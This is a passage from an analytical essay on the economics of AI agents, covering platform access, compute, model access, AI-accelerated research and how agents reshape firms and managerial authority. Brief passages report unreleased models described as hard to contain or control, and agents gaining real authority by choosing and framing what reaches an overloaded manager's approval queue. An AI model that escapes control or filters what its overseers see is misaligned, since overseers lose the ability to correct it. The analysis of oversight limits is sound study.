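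The parties could also avoid the problem by agreeing on access before they spend anything. Zhang and Xu argue that such contracts will have gaps, because agents' abilities, websites and security threats keep changing. That is true of a ten-year contract, but two years of promised access might be enough to recover $14.

### What platforms have to protect

A platform may have good reason to refuse an agent. Retailers detect stolen accounts partly by looking for odd behaviour, such as a customer who suddenly logs in from a data centre and buys three things in ten seconds. An agent acting for the account's owner may behave the same way, so a retailer that allows agents becomes less able to spot thieves.

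Agents can also create far more traffic than people. If 5% of a shop's visitors send agents that each open 400 pages, and the other visitors open ten each, the agents account for about two-thirds of all page views. The shop pays to serve those pages whether or not anyone buys.

Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also told Business Insider that Muse scrapes account data. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them. This answers only part of the complaint, because a stored password can still leak even if the agent never sees it.

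Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app brings its own customers to the restaurant, while Muse uses an account the shopper already has with Amazon.

Privacy is a greater concern on messaging services than in shopping. Zhang and Xu contrast the Amazon dispute with one between WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and Doubao, an AI assistant. An agent that summarises its user's chats also reads messages from people who never agreed to it. Zhang and Xu therefore expect the case for platform control to be stronger in messaging than in shopping, where the user and the agent create more of the value.

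The main argument against user control is the cost to others. Suppose the $24 agent also causes $12 of harm through extra traffic and fraud, and its maker could spend $4 on safeguards that reduce the harm to $2. For simplicity, suppose too that the platform receives no payment from an agent it is required to admit.

| | User and agent's maker | Platform and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control, no investment | $0 | $0 | $0 |
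| User control, no safeguards | +$10 | −$12 | −$2 |
| Certified delegation, with safeguards | +$6 | −$2 | +$4 |

When users control access, the maker has no reason to spend $4 on safeguards, because others bear the harm. Even if the maker bore a third of the harm, as it does in Zhang and Xu's model, the safeguards would save it only $3.33, less than their cost. Certification requires the safeguards for entry, and the agent is still worth building with them.

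The best regime depends on the numbers. If the harm were only $1 to begin with, user control would do better than paying for certification. If no safeguard worked, the platform would be right to keep the agent out. Zhang and Xu find no rule that is best in every case, and they describe their simulations as illustrative rather than estimates of any real dispute.

Their model also leaves out one of the platforms' better arguments: a retailer that loses advertising income to agents might spend less on its site or fraud prevention. In the model, the user's and maker's fallback doesn't depend on what the platform has invested, so strengthening that fallback never directly weakens the platform's reason to invest.

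Certification also shifts the argument to who should write the standards. A platform that wrote them could demand an audit that no small company can afford, which would in effect leave the platform in control of access. Standards written by agents' makers would probably be too lenient.

### How platforms and payment firms admit agents

Much of the technology for certified delegation already exists. OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over a password. The user logs in to the platform and approves certain actions, and the platform gives the program a token that permits only those actions. The user can cancel the token. This would address much of Amazon's concern about stored login details. But the platform has to issue the token, so OAuth doesn't help an agent that the platform wants to keep out. The token's permissions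 also have to be narrow, or a stray token can do as much damage as the one at PocketOS.

A platform also needs to know which agent it is dealing with. A user-agent string is weak identification because any program can copy another's. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses digital signatures instead. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a matching public key to confirm that the request came from that agent, was meant for that shop and is recent. The signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, so a shop could allow browsing and put stricter checks on payments.

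Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released a month earlier, covers an agent's authority to spend. It is based on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised. Users can approve a particular basket at a particular price if they are present, or sign limits in advance if they will be away.

In the earlier café example, the owner could sign a mandate letting the agent spend up to $420 on pastries from one bakery before midnight. The agent would then be authorized to place the usual $400 order while the owner slept, but not a $450 one. Permission records inside an agent serve a similar purpose, but the bakery and the payment company can check a mandate directly. If the owner later disputes the payment, all three have the same evidence, although it doesn't show whether the owner still wanted pastries that day.

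None of these standards requires a shop to accept an agent, and good identification makes it easier to refuse one. Amazon's terms have required agents to identify themselves since 4 March 2026, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*. An agent that complies can still be refused, which helps explain why Perplexity didn't want to label its assistant. Zhang and Xu's certified regime would give developers less reason to avoid labelling their agents, because a platform could no longer refuse a qualified agent just for being automated.

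In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents and how money will change hands. The payment standards can move money from a shopper to a shop, but they don't specify whether the shop should pay the agent's maker for bringing a customer or the maker should pay the shop for letting the agent in.

### Who holds the asset

For now, a platform that customers can't easily replace holds most of the value of access. Whether it gains from keeping agents out depends largely on how it makes money. Amazon made $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025. The Daily Upside's *The Amazon-Perplexity Legal Fight Heralds the Start of the Shop-Bot Wars* points out that the advertising business relies on shoppers whom a well-placed listing can persuade, while an agent looks for the best deal.

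Suppose a retailer earns $2 from each order and another $3 from the adverts a shopper sees on the way. It earns only $2 if an agent places the order and ignores the adverts, but $5 if it blocks the agent and the shopper orders directly. Blocking earns the retailer more unless at least 60% of those shoppers go elsewhere. A carrier that sells no adverts earns $2 whether an agent or a person places the order, so it loses money whenever a blocked customer leaves. Unless agents cause it real trouble, it has little reason to turn away the wholesaler's agent.

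The Daily Upside also describes subtler options than blocking agents. A retailer could allow them but adjust its prices to defeat their bargain-hunting, or it could require shoppers to use its own agent. The retailer's agent would still offer convenience, but its maker would also be selling the goods.

Every agent needs its user's permission, but a single shopper has little influence over a retailer with millions of customers. A business customer can have more. For example, a wholesaler that makes 2,000 bookings a year with one carrier can insist on access for its agent before it spends anything on adapting to the carrier's site. That is also the best time to prevent hold-up, in which the carrier demands better terms once the wholesaler has invested.

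An agent's maker has the weakest position at first, because it needs both the user's permission and the platform's. Its position improves if many people start their shopping with its agent. Shops would then need the agent to consider their products, much as they now need a good place in Amazon's listings, and blocking it would lose them more sales. Amazon may fear Meta partly for this reason, beyond the security problems it describes.

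For most firms that use agents, delegated access is a requirement rather than an advantage. If the carrier admits every customer's agent on the same terms, the wholesaler's rival has the same access. The wholesaler would gain an advantage only from access its rival can't get, such as an exclusive contract to book the carrier's last trucks of the day, and the advantage would end with the contract.

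## Computing capacity and access to the strongest models

An agent with an account at every carrier still needs computers to run its model and a developer willing to supply that model. The wholesaler, like most firms that use agents, owns neither the computers nor the model.

### Computing as labour capacity

A chat model runs when someone types, so a clerk's time limits how much the wholesaler can use it. A clerk who asks 40 questions a day, each taking 15 seconds to answer, uses the model for ten minutes. An agent that watches the tracking feed and reviews customers' accounts around the clock could use a model for up to 1,440 minutes a day, or 144 times as long, and the wholesaler can run ten such agents in parallel. Agents remove most of the limit set by clerks' time, so computing capacity starts to determine how much work the firm can do, as the number of clerks used to.

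Some people already use AI on this scale. In OpenAI's study of its own research, the median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year.

Computing supply is growing quickly, but demand seems to be growing faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as usually measured. The first figure also accounts for chips' memory and the connections between chips, which matter more for agents because the model has to keep a growing history available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* found in June 2026 that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, was far outpacing supply, even though the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4.

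The number of agents the world can run depends heavily on which model they use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion, which assumes they all run on cheap models. A firm with a fixed amount of computing capacity similarly has to choose between many weak agents and a few strong ones.

If the shortage lasts, a firm with a long-term contract for computing could keep its agents working while a rival's agents wait. But any firm with enough money can buy that advantage, so it fails Amit and Schoemaker's condition that a strategic asset be difficult to trade.

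### How quickly a result becomes cheap to copy

Spending on computing also buys more AI capability each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The paper compares the lowest cost of reaching various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, at different dates over three years. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

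At the average rate of decline, a job that costs $26 in computing today will cost $2 in a year and about 15 cents in two. But the price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, and more slowly later.

| When a model first reached this level | Fall in price per year | Cost of the $26 job a year from now |
|---|---|---|
| Just now | 75-fold, if the initial rate lasts | $0.35 |
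| Average | 13-fold | $2.00 |
| Two years ago | 4.7-fold | $5.53 |

Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a firm whose lead depends on the latest model keeps that lead for the shortest time.

These rates are rough. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Epoch AI has pointed out that the decline may also slow, because a model can shrink only so far before it becomes too small for the job.

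Suppose the wholesaler has agents build and test a tool for comparing carriers, which takes 1,000 jobs at $26 each, or $26,000. A rival that waits a year can have an equally good tool for $2,000. The wholesaler would have done better to wait too, unless having the tool to itself for that year was worth at least $24,000.

Waiting is less attractive for work that keeps arriving. If the 1,000 jobs are late orders, the rival can't leave them for a year and has to pay clerks to handle them. If that costs $30 an order, the rival spends $30,000 in the year when the wholesaler spends $26,000. The wholesaler also finishes the year with 1,000 cases that show where its agent went wrong. Some of those lessons will be about the quirks of one model and will be useless with the next, but what the wholesaler learned about its customers will last longer.

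Customers can spend more on AI even as its price falls. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. If prices fell 13-fold while revenue rose 8-fold, customers would be buying about 100 times as much of the same work as a year earlier. The true increase is probably much smaller, because many customers have moved to stronger and more expensive models. Either way, the wholesaler may have moved on to harder jobs by the time the rival can afford last year's.

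Computing is also only part of the price of finished work. Suppose each job needs $26 of computing and $10 of checking. A budget of $1,000 a day then covers 27 jobs. When the computing costs $2, the same budget covers 83, so a 13-fold fall in the price of computing roughly triples the amount of finished work. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article similarly expected the "price of trust" to fall much more slowly than the price of thought. Another, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in computing prices comes from AI companies selling at a loss. If investors are covering part of the price, customers may have to pay that part later.

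### Models that developers keep for themselves

Wingate, Burns and Barney assume that every firm can get the same models when they argue that AI favours nobody. Among models on sale, the choice matters less than it used to. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the top models of four companies were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The scores work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's model, at 1,503, should beat OpenAI's, at 1,481, in about 53% of votes. Votes on single answers may miss differences that appear only over a long agent run, but a firm could still rent any of the four.

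Firms can only rent the models that developers choose to sell. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) found that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described these models as far more capable than the public ones and hard to contain or control even in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

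The sources are anonymous, and employees who oppose a release have a reason to talk to reporters. But there is other evidence that the internal models are stronger, including the results on research speed and cryptography described below.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...*, lists three options that staff are debating. The companies could keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. The first and third would leave all wholesalers in the same position, since none could rent the new models. Under the second, if one wholesaler's software supplier had access and its rival's didn't, the model would be rare in Barney's sense, at least for a while. The developer would probably keep much of the gain, because it could charge the favoured supplier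 for access.

### When research speeds up research

A developer that rents out a chat model can spend the revenue on building a better one, but its customers gain little advantage over each other because they can all rent the same model. If a developer instead keeps for itself an agent that can speed up AI research, it can use the agent to build a successor, which may speed up research even more.

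A step here is the amount of progress that used to take a year. If agents double the speed of research and nothing else changes, each step takes six months and four steps take two years. If each step also makes research 1.5 times as fast, the four steps take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, a little over 14 months in all. In that time, a rival working at the old speed would complete just over one step.

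METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence that something like this has begun. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

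METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, or nearly ten of the roughly twelve extra months of progress Anthropic has made in a year.

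Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This strongly suggests that Anthropic considers such information a strategic asset, since a research method stops being rare once competitors learn it. The redacted evidence isn't necessarily strong, however, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

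Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double overall progress. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to make up for the training runs, which grow at the old rate. Let *a* be the progress that methods used to contribute each year and *c* the progress from training runs. To double the total, methods must improve *x* times as fast, where

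*xa* + *c* = 2(*a* + *c*), so *x* = 2 + *c*/*a*

*x* is 3 if methods used to contribute half of all progress, and 2.5 if they contributed two-thirds. Cotra gives the same range of about 2.5 to 3, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing therefore requires labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra puts the figure at about 10 because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

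If researchers are already working ten times as fast, further gains could arrive quickly, and Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in the same calculation, the tenfold gain in labour has only doubled progress, because experiments still need computing power and the remaining ideas are harder. Research compounds only if each new agent speeds it up more than the next round of harder ideas slows it down.

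The starting figure is also doubtful. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks are becoming too easy, and they cover well-specified tasks, whereas research depends on judgements such as which direction to pursue. Newsroom America gives that judgement as an example of work that is hard to train models to do. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

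However, the results surprised people who had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also argues that the acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that the rate of progress had barely changed.

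Comparisons of released models can't show a lead that developers are keeping to themselves, which weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence against a growing private lead. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones, only slightly further than in October 2025. If private research were compounding, one might expect the gap to grow much faster.

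Developers also have far more computing than their customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A developer must divide its capacity between customers and its own research. If research agents become valuable enough, it may prefer to run them itself, even if customers would pay well for the capacity. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety, so METR could not fully establish how the company allocates its computing, despite having unusual access.

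### Depending on a supplier

Most firms will never compete with Anthropic or OpenAI in AI research, but they may depend on these companies' models for much of their daily work. A supplier can raise its price or withdraw a model, and customers will tolerate more of this when leaving is expensive.

Suppose the wholesaler pays $500 a month for its agent's model. Switching to an equally good model at the same price would cost $6,000, mostly for testing the new model and adjusting the harness. If the wholesaler looks a year ahead, its supplier can raise the price by up to $500 a month, doubling it, before switching would save money. If the wholesaler has already turned its past cases into automatic tests, so that switching costs only $1,200, any increase above $100 a month makes switching worthwhile. Operating records therefore help the firm bargain with its supplier, even if they give it no lead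 over other wholesalers.

The tests also help when a supplier retires a model. A replacement with better benchmark scores may still behave differently, as the two Gemini models in the HALO study did. A wholesaler that had set its permissions to suit one model would have to check them again for the other.

Competition from a model supplier threatens some customers more than others. OpenAI is unlikely to compete with a company that delivers glassware. But a startup that uses OpenAI's models to monitor people's internet bills now competes with Dots, an OpenAI product advertised for the same job. OpenAI sets the price of the models, which is the startup's largest cost, and can give its own product new models first. The startup needs something OpenAI can't easily add, such as an agreement with internet providers to switch customers automatically.

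Open-weight models reduce this dependence because nobody can take away a copy that a firm has already downloaded or raise its price. But if the length of tasks agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent trend suggests, a model four months behind the frontier can finish tasks only a little less than half as long. That may not matter for late orders, which the older model can already handle. Epoch AI found in 2025 that even open models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, and inferred that no fixed level of capability would give a company a lasting market advantage.

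A firm that runs its own model still has to obtain chips, keep the system secure and depend on someone else to release a successor. It may not save money. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because those developers keep making their own models cheaper to run. The wholesaler may do best to keep an open model as a backup, testing it a few times a year but rarely using it. The backup limits what the supplier can charge, provided the supplier believes the wholesaler could switch.

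### Why governments care

Governments treat models and computing as strategic, though often for reasons that have little to do with agents. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

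The government had already reacted on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the country's most sensitive networks and breaks foreign codes, called for an immediate move to the new standards. The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' statement announced no pause, but Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have restricted access to the findings. According to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*, they are also withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

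An unknown weakness in a widely used code is valuable and rare only until someone else finds it or everyone replaces the code. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The case concerns the mathematical ability of AI in general, since the findings would have been just as sensitive if a researcher had got them by typing questions into a chat window.

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target in its "AI Plus" policy for adoption of agents and "new-generation intelligent terminals" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Under this policy, use throughout the economy counts as a national asset, whereas the American response to the cryptography findings was about controlling what a few models can do. But the target counts agents together with AI-equipped devices such as phones, so China could reach 70% with very few agents doing whole jobs.

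Agents that do whole jobs need computing capacity, which China has more trouble getting than the United States does. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, though Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers have moved about $3 billion worth of them through Malaysia. The restrictions cover chips for any kind of AI, but agents give both governments another reason to care about the restrictions, because a country short of chips can run fewer agents as well as train fewer models. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, and China can partly make up for weaker chips by running its agents on smaller, cheaper models.

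## How delegated initiative changes the organisation of firms

A wholesaler with an agent, a model to run it and accounts for it to use still has to decide which work to do itself and which to buy. The glassware wholesaler keeps its own order records but pays carriers to move the crates. Agents change the cost of doing work in-house and the cost of buying it, so they may change how large the firm should be. They also change who makes decisions inside the firm.

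### Why firms exist

Economists in the 1930s often described an economy that prices alone could coordinate. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why such an economy would contain firms, where a worker changes departments "because he is ordered to do so". He answered that using a market has a cost, because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and make a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces most of those contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

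Directing people also has costs. As a firm takes on more work, its managers tend to make more mistakes and each extra task becomes harder to organise. Coase concluded that a firm tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled being puzzled as a student that many Western economists thought nobody could run Russia's economy as one big factory, even though some Western factories were extremely large and ran on plans.

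Agents can lower both the cost of using markets and the cost of managing work inside a firm. An agent that collects quotes from thirty carriers makes it cheaper to hire trucks, and one that plans routes for the wholesaler's own vans makes it cheaper to run a fleet. Coase pointed out in a footnote that most inventions affect both costs. The telephone, for example, would make firms smaller if it cut the first cost by more than the second.

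*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) turns the choice into a formula for legal work. A firm should do a type of work itself if the yearly volume is at least

q* = F / (p − c)

where F is the yearly fixed cost of keeping the knowledge and oversight in-house, c is the in-house cost per job, and p is the outside supplier's price. The formula applies when p is higher than c. Here is how it might work for a wholesaler that needs contracts reviewed:

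| | Fixed cost | In-house cost per contract | Law firm's price | Volume at which in-house is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | £50,000 | £100 | £300 | 250 a year |
| Only the wholesaler uses agents | £30,000 | £50 | £300 | 120 a year |
| The law firm uses them too | £30,000 | £50 | £110 | 500 a year |

With 200 contracts a year, the wholesaler should first use the law firm, then bring the work in-house when it gets agents, and send it back out when the law firm cuts its price.

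A drafting system lowers some of these costs, but a person still has to look for a supplier or notice that a van is idle. An agent with initiative can watch carriers' prices all day, which reduces the first cost on Coase's list. It can also notice an idle van and assign it, which is part of the job Coase gave to the entrepreneur. Initiative therefore lowers the costs of both using markets and managing a firm, and we can't tell from this alone which gains more.

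### Thirty suppliers and one protocol

Klein and Wieczorek, who argue that an agent's accumulated context can be a strategic asset, expect markets to gain more in many fields. In their model, a firm coordinates specialised outside agents, and the total cost of doing so has three parts:

coordination cost = integration + verification + governance

Integration is the cost of keeping the suppliers' systems connected, verification is the cost of checking their work, and governance is the cost of audits and rules for each task. Klein and Wieczorek assume that governance costs the same per task however the suppliers connect, so the result depends on integration and verification costs.

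If each of 30 suppliers needs its own link to every other, there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 links to maintain, compared with 30 if they all connect to one shared protocol. A 31st supplier adds 30 links in the first case and one in the second.

This comparison overstates the protocol's advantage in a case like the wholesaler's. Its carriers need to connect only to the wholesaler, so it would have 30 links with or without the protocol. A shared protocol would still make each link cheaper to build, but the large saving arises only where suppliers depend on one another's systems.

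Checking costs matter more to the result. For a task that involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek put the cost at

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The first term covers checks on each supplier's work alone. It grows more slowly than the number of suppliers if γ is below 1, which requires the firm to reuse the same tests from one supplier to the next. The second term covers checks that the suppliers' results agree, such as whether the truck, the warehouse and the customs agent all have the same date. Here q is the share of suppliers whose work has to agree. With b at £1, d at 10p and γ at 0.5, the cost of checking one task would be:

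| Suppliers in the task | No results have to agree | Half the suppliers' results have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | £2.00 | £2.80 |
| 16 | £4.00 | £16.80 |

Using four times as many suppliers doubles the cost in the first column and multiplies it by six in the second. So γ must be below 1, and q must also stay low. Klein and Wieczorek accept this and exclude work such as settling payments, where every record has to match.

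They also acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1 rather than deriving it, and that their evidence so far is anecdotal. Their company, Mantix, would benefit if firms reorganised in this way. But they do make two testable predictions: adding a supplier should take about the same effort however many a firm already has, and coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as the number of suppliers grows.

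They don't expect every firm to shrink. In fields such as law and medicine, where knowledge goes out of date quickly, an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across hundreds of clients. In fields where knowledge is stable, such as logistics, they expect cheaper management to matter more and firms to grow. Their theory suggests that a company that delivers glassware, for example, may get larger.

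Companies that sell specialised AI products could shrink sooner. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that customers bought complete AI packages for accounting or law because connecting separate parts cost more than the package's extra price. If an agent can connect the parts cheaply, customers will pay only for what it can't easily assemble. But the package also gave them one company to complain to. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that somebody has to be accountable for an action even when several suppliers contributed to it. A wholesaler that replaces one supplier with five may pay less, but then have to work out for itself which of them was responsible for a lost shipment.

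### Why agents could make firms larger

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that the usual limits on a firm's size come from people. Employees can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather not work, so firms pay for meetings and supervision. Agents exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk.

Growth might then lead to further growth. An agent's work produces data that can improve the agent, and the firm can copy the improvement to every other agent it runs. A firm with 100,000 late orders a year would therefore learn faster than one with 1,000. Firms might also spread into new industries if agents trained for one kind of work turn out to be good at another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that Koh helped develop, in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms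 into one with a few very large ones.

Hadfield and Koh's chapter surveys open questions and doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Some early experience points the other way, because agents have coordination problems too. Two of the agents running Skyfall AI's acquired businesses kept passing the same task back and forth. Hadfield and Koh also accept that nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising, so a firm that saves money on supervising employees who might shirk may have to spend it on supervising agents.

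Copying an agent also makes mistakes less independent. Suppose each of 50 clerks has a 2% chance of misreading a new customs rule. On average one of them will get it wrong, and a colleague will probably notice. If 50 copies of one agent have the same 2% chance but always read the rule alike, usually none will get it wrong, but one time in 50 they all will. The average number of errors is the same, but a firm using the agents needs enough money to survive all 50 making the error at once. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse.

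No study has yet measured whether agents do more to reduce the cost of using markets or the cost of managing work in-house. The answer probably differs between activities within one firm, so a wholesaler might sell its delivery vans and bring its contract reviews in-house in the same year.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

Somebody has to decide what a firm's agents do, whichever activities the firm keeps in-house. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority can reverse any of a subordinate's proposals. But a manager who knows little about a case will usually approve the proposal, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

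"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) argues that a subordinate gains real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, when the superior is overloaded or has to decide quickly. Both conditions are common when an AI agent works faster than the person who approves its actions.

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to hand over formal authority. Subordinates who fear that the boss will overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so letting them decide encourages initiative. This reason is much weaker for software. A firm can set how much an agent investigates by changing its instructions and computing budget, and overruling the agent doesn't reduce its later effort. A firm can therefore keep the formal right to decide without losing the agent's initiative, but it will still lose real authority if its managers can't keep up with the agent's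 work.

### One approval queue

Each day, 120 late orders reach a manager at the wholesaler, and the agent has attached a workable remedy to 90% of them. Checking a case properly takes ten minutes, because the manager has to read the customer's history and consider alternatives. The manager has two hours, enough for 12 cases, and approves the rest of the agent's proposals without checking them properly.

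A remedy that the manager chooses after a proper check is worth £20 to the firm on average. The agent's choice is worth 80% as much, because the firm scores it on how quickly it closes cases, and it offers a credit when a phone call would have been better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, leaving out the cost of the manager's time, the average value of a case is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where E is the chance that the manager is informed (0.1), B is the value of the manager's choice (£20), e is the chance that the agent has a remedy (0.9), and α is how much of the value the agent's choice preserves (0.8). This comes to £2.00 + £12.96 = £14.96. If the manager rejected everything unchecked, only the £2.00 would remain, so approving on sight is sensible.

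The agent decides 81% of the cases and the manager 10%, while the other 9% get no remedy. But the firm's log records a human approval for every remedy, so an auditor who read only the log would conclude that a person was in charge.

Hiring more managers wouldn't help much. Checking the other 108 cases would take 18 hours, cost £720 at £40 an hour, and add about £605 of value. As with the bookkeeping firm's tax returns, choosing better cases to check would help more. Checking 12 cases picked at random recovers about £67 a day. If the firm can use its record of past corrections to find 12 cases that account for half the value it would lose without any checks, it recovers £336 in the same two hours.

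The manager may also be the wrong person to decide last. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which several parties handle a decision in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce one. Whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. If the agent corrects 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 6% of right ones, its ratio is 10. A careful manager who corrects 30% and spoils 2% has a ratio of 15 and should decide last. A tired one who corrects 5% and spoils 1% has a ratio of 5, so the firm would make fewer errors if the agent decided last. The model assumes a choice between two options, one of them clearly right, which fits choosing a customs code but not deciding on a £40 credit.

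According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a person's approval is meaningful only if they can examine the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Attaching an explanation or a confidence score to each proposal is not enough, because such additions haven't reliably improved the decisions that people and AI make together. The manager in the example is allowed to do all of these things but has no time to do any of them for 108 of the 120 cases.

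Initiative shifts real authority further, because an agent that finds its own work also decides what reaches the queue. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's theory to AI systems and warns that a system that selects and frames the options can gain real authority while managers keep the final signature. The manager can reject a bad credit, but has nothing to review if the agent doesn't mention that a shop has stopped ordering. To find such cases, the manager would have to spend some of the two hours looking at customers the agent left out.

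One expert can oversee only so many AI agents before becoming exhausted or missing too many errors. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), that number still needs to be established. Managers of people face a similar limit, which management scholars call the span of control. The limit for agents surely depends on the work. One person might oversee a hundred agents that change delivery dates but only two that negotiate contracts.

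### Who can direct agents well

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at how people and agents divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work.

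Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert to about twelve. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and hard evidence, such as passing tests, showed it. Adjusted for the type and value of the work, the verified success rate was 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

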